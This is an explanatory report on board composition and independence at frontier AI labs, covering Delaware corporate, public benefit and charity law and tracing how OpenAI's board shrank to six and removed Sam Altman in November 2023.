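# Board composition and independence at frontier AI labs: can a few outside directors constrain founders and investors?

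## What does a board do, and what makes a director independent?

A board of directors holds the highest legal authority inside a company or charity. Most directors have other jobs. They meet several times a year to settle the largest questions, and they choose the person who runs the organisation from day to day. Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Two of them, OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT) and Anthropic (which makes Claude), have taken the unusual step of giving some legal power over the business to people with no financial stake in it. The reasoning is that founders want to build and investors want a return, so somebody else should be able to stop them when their plans would harm the public.

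Whether a few outside directors can constrain founders and investors depends first on what the law lets a board do. For both companies, that is largely Delaware law, because they are incorporated there.

### What a board can do

Stockholders provide a company's capital, but its directors have the power to manage it, which the legal practice note *Fiduciary Duties of the Board of Directors* (2023) describes as a cardinal precept of Delaware law. Section 141 of the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* subchapter lets the board manage the business itself or direct the people who do. In all but small companies, the board directs, while executives hire staff, sign contracts and decide what to build next. The board appoints the chief executive, sets their pay, can dismiss them, and approves major decisions such as a large issue of shares or a sale of the company. Some of the largest transactions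 also need the stockholders' consent, as the state's introduction to its company law, *The Delaware Way*, explains.

These powers are defaults. A company's certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state, can give some of the board's powers to other people, and its bylaws can set a different way of choosing officers. Whether a board can dismiss its chief executive therefore depends on what these documents say.

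Unless the certificate of incorporation or bylaws set another figure, a board needs a majority of its directors present to hold a vote, and a majority of those present to pass a motion. On a board of six, four directors must attend, and if only four do, three votes are enough. The board can act without a meeting only if every director consents in writing. The board or the company's founding documents can also give nearly all of the board's authority to a committee of as few as one director, though the committee cannot change the bylaws or approve matters that the law reserves for a stockholder vote.

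Delaware law also entitles directors to inspect the company's books and records for any purpose reasonably related to their role. In practice, boards learn most of what they know from reports written by executives, and section 141 protects directors who rely on such reports in good faith. Few people would accept a part-time seat without that protection, but it also lets a director meet every legal duty while knowing little beyond what the chief executive's staff chose to pass on.

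### Who chooses directors, and who can sue them

The AI cases involve three legal forms, which differ in who elects the board, what goals the directors must pursue and who can sue them.

| | Ordinary Delaware company | Public benefit corporation | Charity whose board elects its successors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses directors | Stockholders | Stockholders | The sitting directors |
| What directors must pursue | Long-term value for stockholders | A balance between stockholders, people whom the company materially affects, and a stated public benefit | The charity's purpose |
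| Who can sue over a breach | Stockholders | Stockholders, who need a minimum holding for claims about the balance | The attorney general and, generally, fellow directors |

In an ordinary company, holders of a majority of the voting shares can normally remove any director, with or without cause. One exception is important for AI companies. The certificate of incorporation can give one class of shares the right to elect particular directors, and then only holders of that class can remove those directors without cause. A single share with this right can give its holder more control over the board than billions of dollars' worth of shares without it.

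Directors of an ordinary company owe it and its stockholders a duty of loyalty (to put the company's interests ahead of their own) and a duty of care (to inform themselves before they decide). A stockholder with one share can sue over a breach, subject to procedural conditions, but such suits often fail because under the business judgment rule Delaware courts defer to directors who acted loyally and carefully. Directors must seek long-term value for stockholders and may look after employees, customers or the public only as a means to it (Greco and Guarnera, 2026, *Del. Ruling Clarifies Public Benefit Corp. Fiduciary Duties*). When a board sells control of the company, its duty narrows to getting the best price reasonably available, under the Revlon doctrine, named after a 1986 case. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at UC Berkeley, gave Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example in La Nación's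 *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*. Even if the directors had thought Musk the wrong person to police public debate, they would have breached their duties by refusing an offer far above what their advisers thought the company was worth.

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose stockholders elect the board, as in an ordinary corporation. But section 365 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter requires directors to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its certificate of incorporation.

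Delaware's first ruling on the duties of public benefit corporation (PBC) directors came in July 2026, thirteen years after the state created the form. MPower Financing, a PBC short of cash, had accepted a rescue from two existing investors that would raise their combined stake from about 25% to nearly 85%. One of the two already had two designees on the board, so the board left the negotiation to a special committee of independent directors, according to Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. Other stockholders sued, arguing that the committee had not searched properly for a better offer. The court dismissed the case. It held that PBC directors have no duty to seek the highest price to the exclusion of everything else, and that the statute protects any decision that is informed, disinterested and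 not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it.

That protection covers a board that gives up revenue for safety, and also one that considers the safety question, informs itself and chooses the revenue. The MPower ruling barely explores the second case, because the plaintiffs complained only about money, not that the committee had neglected the public benefit. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told La Nación that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly.

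The means of enforcing the balance are also weak. Under Section 365, directors owe the intended beneficiaries no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit. Only stockholders can sue to enforce the balance, and they must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national exchange, the lesser of 2% and $2 million worth of shares. Stockholders in a private company worth $100 billion would therefore need about $2 billion of stock between them to sue. If it went public, they would need only $2 million. Listing lets many more people sue, but they are all investors, and few investors want the company to earn less. The other check is a statement the company must give stockholders at least every two years on how well it has promoted its public benefit, measured against objectives and standards that its own board adopted. The company need not publish the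 statement unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

A charity has no stockholders. Some charities have voting members who elect the board. In others, such as the charity at the top of OpenAI's corporate group in 2023, the sitting directors fill vacancies themselves. Directors of such a charity owe their duties to the charity and its purpose, and no outsider can vote them out.

The state attorney general protects the public's interest in charities. According to The ALI Adviser, common-law courts gave attorneys general the task of representing the public as the ultimate beneficiary of charitable trusts, and this authority now extends to charities of every legal form. In most states nobody else has the power and standing to investigate and pursue self-dealing or breaches of duty by a charity's directors, according to NAAG (2021), the association of state attorneys general. The legal scholar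 Linda Sugin adds that fellow directors can also sue. Donors and beneficiaries generally cannot, and courts dismiss many cases for that reason. In the Delaware case *Oberly v. Kirby*, three siblings claimed that their brother had illegally ousted them from the board of a family foundation and used his position to advance his own business interests. The state's attorney general was a party to the dispute.

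The attorney general's role is especially important when charitable assets pass to a for-profit business. NAAG's *Charities Regulation 101*, which deals with the sale of nonprofit hospitals, includes among the attorney general's tasks making sure that directors and senior managers meet their duties to the nonprofit. But an attorney general may not make a charity's discretionary decisions for it, and The ALI Adviser gives the appointment of new directors and trustees as an example. A self-electing board is therefore the best protected of the three against removal by founders and investors. Since nobody else can vote it out either, no electorate can replace the directors if the board fills up with the chief executive's friends.

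### Three meanings of independence

An outside director is a board member who is not an employee or executive of the organisation. An outside director is called independent if they also have no ties that would bias their judgment. The label means little unless we know which ties count. These may include ties to management, to investors, or to particular people through friendship, family or a shared professional circle.

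Stock exchange rules mainly address directors' independence from management. Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange require most listed companies to have a majority of independent directors. Under Nasdaq's rules, a director is not independent if the company employed them within the past three years, or paid them more than $120,000 in any twelve months of that period for anything other than board service. The board must also decide whether any other relationship would interfere with the director's judgment. Owning shares, even a large stake, does not in itself disqualify a director. This makes sense if the danger is a chief executive who wastes the owners' money, since a large owner has a strong reason to monitor how it is spent. At an AI developer, the danger may be that the owners' interest in revenue prevails over caution, and a director who shares that interest can still pass Nasdaq's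 test.

A listed company is "controlled" if one person, group or other company holds more than half of the votes for directors. Controlled companies are exempt from the rules requiring a majority of independent directors and independent committees for pay and nominations, but their audit committees must still be independent. Anthropic is using the exemption to seat its president on its nominating committee, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*.

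Delaware judges apply a narrower test to each decision separately. Under section 144 of the Delaware Code, a director is "disinterested" in a transaction if they are not a party to it, have no material interest in it, and have no material relationship with anyone who does. A relationship is material if it could reasonably be expected to impair the director's objectivity. It may be familial, financial, professional or other, so friendship can count. A director can still be disinterested if an interested party nominated or elected them. If the board of a listed company has found that a director meets the exchange's independence criteria, the court presumes that the director is disinterested in any transaction to which they are not a party. A plaintiff can rebut that presumption only with substantial and specific facts.

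Helen Marsh is a fictional director of a fictional AI company. She has never worked for the company, and it pays her only a board fee. She is a partner in a venture capital fund that owns 8% of its shares, and she has spent her summer holidays with the chief executive's family for twenty years. She meets Nasdaq's fixed criteria for independence from management, and the fund's stake does not change that, but her fellow directors would also have to consider the friendship. She is not independent of investors. If the company wants to raise money from her fund, she has a financial interest in the decision. If the board is considering whether to delay a profitable product for safety reasons, the fund's returns give her a reason to oppose the delay. If it is considering whether to dismiss the chief executive, the fund might favor dismissal, while her friendship gives her a reason to resist it.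 If she left the fund and gave up her share of its profits, she would be independent of investors too, but her friendship could still influence her vote on the chief executive's dismissal.

### What a board needs to constrain anyone

Independence makes a director more willing to say no. For a refusal to have any effect, the board also needs the legal power to act, the information to know when to act, the time and staff to judge well, and the ability to make its decision last. This report assesses all the cases that follow against these four requirements.

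Legal power is the easiest to check because it is written in certificates, bylaws and statutes. The details matter more than the general grant. A right to elect directors is weaker than a right to make decisions directly. Gadinis told La Nación that the trustees who elect some of Anthropic's directors cannot determine what those directors do day by day, and must go to the trouble of removing them if they disagree.

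Getting information is harder for a board, because the people it supervises produce most of it. A director's right to inspect records helps only if the director already suspects there is something to find. A board that learns of a dangerous product after its release can no longer use its power to prevent that release.

Outside directors also have little time, while executives have the whole company's staff to help prepare their case. MPower's special committee dealt with this by hiring its own lawyers and financial advisers before it approved the rescue. The rescue was a single financing, of a kind such advisers often handle. Each time directors had to judge whether a new AI model was safe to release, they would need comparable help from technical experts who do not answer to the chief executive.

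The fourth requirement, that a decision should last, depends only partly on law. Stockholders who dislike a board's decision can elect a new board. A charity whose directors elect the board has no stockholders to replace them, so its board's decisions are legally the most secure. But no board can stop employees from resigning, investors from withholding the next round of money, or customers and suppliers from going elsewhere. If enough of them threaten to do so, even a board that acted lawfully and on good information must either reverse its decision or risk destroying the company.

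## How did OpenAI come to have a six-member board with no investor on it?

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit charity, OpenAI, Inc., whose directors chose their own successors. When it later needed billions of dollars, it created a business under the nonprofit and gave investors a share of the profits but no vote on who joined the board. Microsoft could therefore invest $13 billion without gaining a seat. The board had nine members at the end of 2022. It shrank to six because three left in the first seven months of 2023, including the one closest to investors, and the remaining directors did not replace them.

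### A board that elected itself

OpenAI's founding documents, included in the *Initial Registration Form* (2017) that the nonprofit sent to California's attorney general, gave outsiders no way to vote anyone onto the board. The certificate of incorporation ruled out shares. The bylaws, in force from January 2016, made the directors the nonprofit's only voting members and gave them the exclusive right to elect and remove directors and to amend the bylaws.

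When the directors acted as the board, they followed the usual rule that written consent must be unanimous, but when they acted as members, they needed only the signatures of a majority and no advance notice. On a board of seven, four directors could have removed the other three by signing a document, without warning them. An evenly split board could neither add nor remove directors.

ProPublica's *Openai Inc* lists the directors OpenAI named in each year's tax filing. Loeber pieced together most of the dates in *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* from those filings, archived web pages and LinkedIn profiles.

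| Date | Change | Background of new directors | Directors afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | Sam Altman and Elon Musk become co-chairs | Founders | 2 |
| By end of 2016 | Chris Clark joins | Employee (chief operating officer) | 3 |
| March 2017 | Holden Karnofsky joins | Outside director; founder of Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded OpenAI | 4 |
| By end of 2017 | Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever join | Founders and employees | 6 |
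| By February 2018 | Musk and Clark leave | | 4 |
| March 2018 | Reid Hoffman joins | Outside director; venture capitalist whose foundation invested in OpenAI | 5 |
| April 2018 | Adam D'Angelo joins | Outside director; chief executive of Quora, a question-and-answer site | 6 |
| September 2018 | Sue Yoon joins | Outside director; formerly at a venture capital firm | 7 |
| November 2018 | Tasha McCauley joins | Outside director; technology entrepreneur | 8 |
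| 2019 or 2020 | Shivon Zilis joins, Yoon leaves | Outside director; executive at Musk's companies | 8 |
| May 2021 | Will Hurd joins | Outside director; former Republican congressman | 9 |
| Autumn 2021 | Helen Toner joins, Karnofsky leaves | Outside director; AI policy researcher at Georgetown University | 9 |
| Early 2023 | Hoffman leaves | | 8 |
| March 2023 | Zilis leaves | | 7 |
| July 2023 | Hurd leaves | | 6 |

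The board grew beyond the limit in OpenAI's original bylaws, which allowed between one and seven directors. OpenAI (2019) named eight directors when it announced its for-profit arm that March, and its tax filing for 2022 lists nine. The directors could amend the bylaws at any time, so they had most likely raised the limit by early 2019. Otherwise the board broke its own rules for about four years. In either case, the limit did not keep the board at six in 2023, since even a maximum of seven would have left room for one more.

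Some of the dates are uncertain. Hoffman's LinkedIn profile gives March 2018 as his start, but OpenAI's tax filing for 2018 doesn't list him. OpenAI named Zilis as a director in March 2019, but its tax filing for 2019 lists Yoon instead. Zilis testified that she joined in 2020, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*, a report from the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Loeber wondered whether Jonathan Levy, an early officer, had also been a director. The registration form shows he was not, because it lists him only as secretary and treasurer.

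### Investors' money without investors' votes

The founders first expected donations to pay for their research, and Musk pledged $1 billion. OpenAI's tax filings show about $97 million in contributions from 2016 through 2018. In 2018 the nonprofit spent slightly more than it took in.

OpenAI (2025) gave its account of what happened next in a court filing answering Musk's lawsuit. While building a system to play the video game Dota, its researchers found that more computing power kept improving the results. OpenAI's goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever came to estimate that building AGI would cost $10 billion, about a hundred times what donors had given.

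By 2017 all four founders favored creating a for-profit company. According to OpenAI, Musk demanded to be its chief executive, own most of its shares and control most of its board. The others refused, and Sutskever wrote to him that it was a bad idea to create a structure in which Musk could become a dictator. They also turned down his proposal to merge OpenAI into Tesla, and he left the board in February 2018. OpenAI wrote this account while defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk, who claims that Altman and Brockman breached their duty to use the nonprofit's assets only for its mission. Both sides agree that the founders were disputing control before OpenAI had any outside investors.

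The structure that OpenAI announced in 2019 brought in private capital while leaving the nonprofit's board in charge. TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters* traces the line of control, which ran as follows:

1. The OpenAI nonprofit and its self-electing board stood at the top.
2. The nonprofit wholly owned a company called OpenAI GP LLC.
3. OpenAI GP LLC controlled the business, which at first was a limited partnership called OpenAI LP. In a limited partnership, a general partner runs the firm, while limited partners supply money and share the profits.
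4. Investors and employees held limited partners' interests. They could earn a return, but they elected nobody to the nonprofit's board.

OpenAI later added layers to its corporate structure, forming OpenAI Global, LLC in December 2022 and converting the original partnership into OpenAI OpCo, LLC the following month. A holding company pooled the interests of the nonprofit, employees and investors, and owned most of OpenAI Global, in which Microsoft held a minority economic interest. The nonprofit's board remained in control throughout these changes.

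OpenAI LP was a "capped-profit" company, meaning that its investors' returns were limited and anything above the limit belonged to the nonprofit. OpenAI set the limit for the first round at 100 times the investment, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. It said it expected lower multiples in later rounds. The cap would matter only after an enormous success. Until then, first-round investors had the usual reasons to want more revenue, so protection against commercial pressure had to come mainly from denying investors control.

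OpenAI put warnings for investors and employees in large purple boxes at the front of their paperwork. In the company agreement of Aestas, LLC (2023), part of its group, OpenAI told holders that the mission took precedence over profit, that the company might never make a profit, and that it could reinvest all its cash without owing them anything. Unlike ordinary shareholders, holders could not vote against the directors in charge and needed the company's consent to transfer their interests.

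McCauley, who joined the board a few months before OpenAI announced the new structure, later testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about it because it was designed to resist pressure from investors. Piedmont Exedra reported that she also thought it could work only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed. The structure gave the directors legal power but did not give them more information.

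### Who counted as independent

OpenAI's 2019 rules defined a conflict of interest mainly as a financial stake in the partnership. Only a minority of directors could hold such stakes, and only directors without them could vote when the interests of investors or employees might conflict with the mission, such as in decisions about payouts. OpenAI later committed to having a majority of independent directors, which the open letter Not For Private Gain counts among the safeguards of the old structure. In its 2023 public description of its structure, OpenAI added that its independent directors held no equity in the company.

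The voting rule is easier to apply to payouts than to the release of a new model that would bring in revenue but might be dangerous. Investors' interests and the mission may also conflict over such a release, so on a strict reading any director with a stake should have abstained. Employees on the board who held stakes would then have lost their votes on some of OpenAI's most important decisions, including ones where their technical knowledge was most useful.

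A test based on stakes in OpenAI also missed some ties that could bias a director. Hoffman's charitable foundation was one of OpenAI's first investors, and he was also a director of Microsoft. Any return on the foundation's investment would have gone to the foundation rather than to him, but he still had more reason than most outside directors to think like an investor. D'Angelo's company Quora was developing Poe, a chat platform that used OpenAI's models and partly competed with OpenAI. Loeber thought D'Angelo should have resigned when he began work on it. Karnofsky resigned in 2021, citing a potential conflict because his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic.

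Zilis had worked for Musk, and in July 2022 she told Altman and Brockman that he was the father of her twins. The board considered the matter and let her stay. She testified that as a director she did not discuss her OpenAI work with him. The nonprofit also paid her $200,000 in 2020, according to its tax filing, and related organizations paid her $100,000 in 2021 and $75,000 in 2022. ProPublica's summary does not give the reason for these payments. Under Nasdaq's rules, the $200,000 would have disqualified her as an independent director unless it was a fee for board service.

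The board also faced conflicts unrelated to stakes in OpenAI. While Zilis was a director, it considered a large energy contract with Helion, a nuclear fusion company in which Altman and Brockman had a financial interest. They disclosed the interest and did not vote. The bylaws allowed such contracts if a majority of the disinterested directors knew the facts and approved them in good faith. Zilis testified that the deal struck her as "super out of left field" and a major bet on a technology that Helion had not shown could work at scale. An executive who abstains may already have decided which deal the board would consider and what it would hear about the alternatives.

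### What Microsoft received instead of a seat

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, as part of a deal to supply it with computing power, and another $10 billion in 2023. *OpenAI's 'unusual' board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission* (Confino, 2023) puts Microsoft's total investment at $13 billion. Investors on that scale usually expect a board seat, but neither Microsoft nor venture firms such as Sequoia Capital, Khosla Ventures and Thrive had any power at board level, according to *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023).

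The legal reason is simple. Microsoft's money bought an interest in the business, while the nonprofit's directors alone elected the board. They could have elected a Microsoft nominee, and Microsoft could have tried to make that a condition of investing. Its reasons for going without are less clear, but its contracts gave it much of what a company might want from a seat:

- **Technology.** Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology, and the 2023 agreement widened its rights to some of OpenAI's intellectual property.
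- **Revenue.** According to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, the terms in force before October 2025 reportedly gave it about 20% of OpenAI's revenue.
- **Computing.** Microsoft supplied much of the computing power that OpenAI's models needed. By 2025 its contract included a right of first refusal, meaning that it could claim new computing business before OpenAI gave the work to another supplier.
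- **Safety review.** OpenAI and Microsoft jointly created a Deployment Safety Board to review potentially risky models before release. Despite its name, this was a review body within the partnership and had no authority over the nonprofit's directors.

Under one term that favored the nonprofit, Microsoft would lose its access to the technology if the nonprofit's board declared that OpenAI had developed AGI. A few directors without a financial stake could thus have cut off OpenAI's largest investor from what might become its most valuable technology. That power would have been hard to use while OpenAI depended on Microsoft's computers. Confino called the ability to withhold computing power a "bigger trump card" than anything OpenAI's other investors held. Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told him that OpenAI's investors had little formal say in its governance but "a lot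 to say because they provide the capital".

A board without an investor on it could still make a bad deal with one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified in 2026 that the nonprofit gave up significant value in the 2023 deal with Microsoft without properly assessing what it received in return. Musk's lawyers paid Schizer for his testimony and asked him to assume facts that they still had to prove. Microsoft's lawyer answered that the nonprofit's stake was by then worth an estimated $200 billion, and asked which part of its mission it could not afford. Schizer replied that a more careful board could have had more money. The stake's later value does not show whether the nonprofit got a good deal, because it might have kept a larger share, or Microsoft might have refused to invest on other terms. Zilis, who was not on the company's payroll, voted for the deal, so the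 votes of employee directors do not fully explain its approval.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, publicly objected to the arrangement only after the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Nadella learned of the decision one minute before the public did, according to an Axios report cited by Confino. Three days later he told Bloomberg that "surprises are bad". He said Microsoft would remain OpenAI's partner but push for changes to its governance. Microsoft soon obtained a non-voting observer seat on the board.

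### How nine directors became six

Hoffman was the first of the three to leave, in January 2023 according to his LinkedIn profile, though the press did not report it until March. He said he left because of potential conflicts with his investments. A reader of Loeber's timeline, citing the news site Semafor, wrote that Altman had forced Hoffman out. Both accounts could be true, since a real conflict would also have given Altman a reason to press him to leave.

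Zilis resigned on March 23. Loeber found no stated reason and considered it speculation that she was forced out over her children with Musk. The board had known about them since the previous summer. Another suggested cause is Musk's public hostility to OpenAI, which grew later. Hurd left in July to run for president and dropped out of the race in October. American charities may not take part in election campaigns, so having a candidate on the board would have been an obvious problem.

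Their departures left three employees and three outside directors:

- Altman was chief executive, Brockman was president and chaired the board, and Sutskever was chief scientist. All three were founders.
- D'Angelo ran Quora. McCauley was chief executive of GeoSim Systems, which makes 3D models of cities, and Toner worked on AI policy at Georgetown. Fox Business' *Meet the OpenAI board members that ousted Sam Altman* described their positions on the board as unpaid, and the tax filings for the years up to 2023 show no pay for any of them.

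Altman told a Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that most of OpenAI's directors were independent. This was correct if "independent" meant only that a director was not an employee, since four of the seven directors (D'Angelo, Hurd, McCauley and Toner) worked elsewhere. Hurd left two months later. By that definition, only three of the remaining six directors were independent, short of the majority the board had promised. The board could still meet its 2019 rule that only a minority of directors hold financial stakes, which was easier to satisfy because Altman said he held no equity in OpenAI.

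The board could have restored that majority by electing one more outside director. Loeber suspected a deadlock, and the reader who commented on his timeline cited reports in *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* that the directors had reached a stalemate over candidates. The original bylaws help explain how a stalemate could last. They required a majority of the votes cast at a meeting to elect a director, set no deadline for filling a vacancy, and gave nobody outside the board the power to break a tie. Once the board had six members, three could block any candidate. Each group had a strong reason to do so, because a seventh director might hold the deciding vote in every later dispute between them.

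This cannot be the whole explanation, because outside directors still held four of the board's seven seats between March and July. If they had agreed on a candidate, they could have elected that person over the objections of all three employees. Either they did not agree, or they were unwilling to impose a new colleague on the people who ran the company. Boards commonly prefer consensus on appointments, and before July the outside directors may not have expected to lose their majority.

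Laurie Yoler, a venture capitalist who had sat on more than 25 company boards, told MacLellan that companies do better with a larger board and a broader mix of experience. She said any board has to handle problems in its relations with big partners, employees and the chief executive. The board's departures had left it without an experienced investor and a former congressman who might have helped with such problems.

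The three departures also reduced the number of votes needed for a drastic decision, from five of nine directors to four of six. Loeber thought that Altman's dismissal would have been less likely if even one of the three had stayed. That director might have changed a colleague's mind, but one more vote against the dismissal would not have been enough to stop it, because four of seven is still a majority. Two more votes against would have tied the vote at four to four, and the motion would have failed.

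## How could four directors remove OpenAI's chief executive?

By November 2023 the OpenAI nonprofit's board had six members, so four votes made a majority. The three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner, needed a vote from one of the three employees on the board. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the company's chief scientist, gave them that vote and also compiled much of the evidence they acted on. Most of what the public knows about the decision comes from Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which included testimony from Sutskever, Toner, McCauley, Altman and Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer.

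### How the four directors reached their decision

Sutskever considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year before he acted. In an October 2025 deposition, he said it had not been feasible until a majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The departures of Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd in 2023 created that majority.

*Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports Toner's trial testimony that a starting point for the decision to remove Altman was Sutskever confiding his concerns. Sutskever then talked with all three outside directors, and one of them (most likely D'Angelo, he recalled) asked whether he had screenshots. Murati supplied most or all of the screenshots, and Sutskever built a 52-page memo around them. He sent it only to the outside directors, in a disappearing email, because he feared a leak.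 He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away. He also wrote a separate memo criticizing Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and board chair.

On November 16, 2023, the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). They told Altman the next day on a Google Meet call without Brockman. Minutes later, in a second surprise meeting, they removed Brockman from the board, according to Loeber.

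Evan Epstein, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, asked MacLellan how a board could meet without its chair's knowledge. The nonprofit's original bylaws suggest that the directors could have removed Altman without a meeting. To do so, the board needed every director's signature, and Altman and Brockman would not have signed. But four of the six directors, acting as the nonprofit's members, could first have removed those two from the board without notice. The four remaining directors could then have dismissed Altman as chief executive by unanimous consent.

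It is unclear whether they took this route. A document with four signatures fits it, but Loeber's account of two successive meetings on November 17 fits it less well. The directors may also have amended the bylaws since 2016. The law firm WilmerHale, which later reviewed the removal for OpenAI, concluded that the board had acted within its broad discretion.

The directors told almost nobody in advance. Murati presumably knew, since they had chosen her to take over. The board had no duty to consult investors and did not consult even Microsoft. Brockman learned of his own removal only after Altman learned of his.

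### What the board told the public

The only reason the board gave for removing Altman in its November 17 announcement was that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its work (OpenAI, 2023). The board said it had reached this conclusion after a "deliberative review process", but gave no example of anything he had said or withheld. It expected a "seamless transition" under Murati and said that Brockman would give up the chair but keep his job and report to her, though he resigned instead.

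The board also said that a majority of its members were independent. The removals had restored that majority by leaving three outside directors on a board of four.

Over the weekend the company told its employees that the dismissal had nothing to do with malfeasance or with its financial, business, safety or security practices. It blamed a breakdown in communications between Altman and the board, but did not say what Altman had done. On Sunday the board said in a second statement that Altman's lack of transparency had undermined its ability to supervise the company, but again it gave no example.

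### How many votes it took

The board shrank three times in 2023, and the number of votes needed to remove Altman fell from five to four when Zilis left in March. The table below assumes that every director votes, with Sutskever for removal and Altman and Brockman against.

| Period in 2023 | Directors | Outside directors | Votes needed for removal | Outside votes needed in addition to Sutskever's | Other directors whom Altman and Brockman must win over to block it |
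|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before Hoffman left in January | 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 of 6 | 3 |
| January to March | 8 | 5 | 5 | 4 of 5 | 2 |
| March to July | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 of 4 | 2 |
| From July | 6 | 3 | 4 | 3 of 3 | 1 |

A smaller board made the removal easier to arrange. At the start of the year Sutskever would have needed the support of four outside directors. By the autumn he needed only three, so there was one fewer person who might object or leak the discussions.

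The smaller board also made the removal easier to stop. In January Altman and Brockman would have had to win over three of the other seven directors, but by November they needed only one of the other four. Those four therefore had a strong reason to keep the plan secret from Altman. Secrecy made it hard for them to check the evidence or prepare investors and staff for the news.

The outside directors had more voting power on the nine-member board. Five of the six could have dismissed Altman without any employee's vote, while in November 2023 they could not act without one. Yet Sutskever thought the larger board was hopeless because too many of its members were friendly with Altman. Outside directors were not necessarily willing to vote against the chief executive. That year's departures ended their majority, but also removed people who might have supported Altman.

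A formal meeting might have required fewer votes than a signed document. If only Altman and the three outside directors had attended, three votes would have been enough under Delaware's default rule. The outside directors would still have needed an employee to attend, and Altman could have tried to break the quorum by leaving. They would also have had to defend a decision that only half the board had voted for.

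The same threshold protected Toner. In October 2023, after she published a paper that criticized OpenAI and praised its rival Anthropic, Sutskever and Altman discussed whether she should leave the board. Sutskever testified that he had at one point supported this. The three employees would have needed an outside director's vote to remove her, just as the outside directors needed Sutskever's vote to remove Altman weeks later.

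Once Altman and Brockman were gone, the board had four members and needed three votes for a majority, so the three outside directors could act without Sutskever. When he changed his mind and signed a letter calling for Altman's return, he could not reverse the decision alone.

### What the directors held against Altman

Toner testified that the directors objected to "a pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight, and to how he managed his executives. She said no single event led to the dismissal. In testimony covered by Piedmont Exedra, McCauley described similar "buckets of concerns" and said the directors had come to doubt whether they could trust what Altman told them.

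The evidence for this pattern varies in strength. Murati wrote her complaints and Sutskever wrote his memo before the removal, so neither could have tailored those documents to the later lawsuit. Witnesses testified under oath two or three years after the events. Toner had already told part of her story in a 2024 podcast, but not under oath (Robertson and Lopatto, 2026).

#### Management

The earliest published document is a list of complaints that Murati wrote on September 30, 2022, and apparently gave to Altman. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was causing chaos, and that teams kept changing direction under pressure. She asked him to bring his concerns to her directly so that she would not hear them from others. She also wrote that his position on a $100 million revenue target was that it "didn't matter how we got to this number".

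Sutskever's 2023 memo was much harsher. On its first page, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of pitting executives against one another. He confirmed at trial that he had written the memo, and Ortutay and O'Brien reported that he believed this behavior was reducing trust and productivity at the company. Murati testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

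Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, told Altman that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he had lied to or misled them. Altman replied that he was not aware of what they had said but did not agree, according to The Mendocino Voice. He told the jury he believed he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson.

Murati's 2022 list is strong evidence that senior staff had serious complaints long before anyone called a vote. It is weaker evidence of dishonesty, because most of it concerns priorities and chains of command, which executives at many fast-growing companies complain about. The accusation of lying rests more on the 2023 memo and what the witnesses said later.

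#### The launch of ChatGPT

Toner testified that the board learned of ChatGPT's November 2022 release through social media, not from OpenAI's leaders, according to the Daily Journal. Robertson and Lopatto reported that she had seen screenshots on Twitter. Slashdot's *Sam Altman's Management Style Comes Under the Microscope At OpenAI Trial* gives a slightly different version from Business Insider, in which Toner first heard of the release when an OpenAI employee asked another director whether the board knew about it. The two accounts could both be true if the question prompted her to look online, and in neither had Altman told her.

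"The board" here can only mean its outside members, because Altman, Brockman and Sutskever were also directors and ran the company that was releasing the product. Toner said she was not surprised, because she was used to the board not being well informed.

How much this counts against Altman depends on what he had a duty to tell the board. Directors of an ordinary software company would not expect to approve each product, but OpenAI's board existed to make sure that the company's technology benefited humanity, and its outside members could not weigh the risks of a public release they had not heard of. The episode is good evidence that information did not reach them. It does not show that Altman set out to hide the launch, and OpenAI's leaders may not have foreseen how popular ChatGPT would become.

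#### The OpenAI Startup Fund

Field lists Altman's ownership stake in the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young companies, among the things he allegedly lied to the directors about or did not tell them. The complaint concerns disclosure, which mattered because OpenAI's rules on conflicts depended on knowing who had a financial interest in what. A chief executive may have legitimate reasons to hold a fund in his own name, and legal ownership does not always bring a share of the profits.

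OpenAI did not mention the fund in its summary of WilmerHale's findings. It said the removal had not arisen from concerns about OpenAI's finances, and Altman denied being dishonest in general. The summary does not settle whether he told the directors about the fund, because they could have cared about an undisclosed interest without worrying about the company's accounts.

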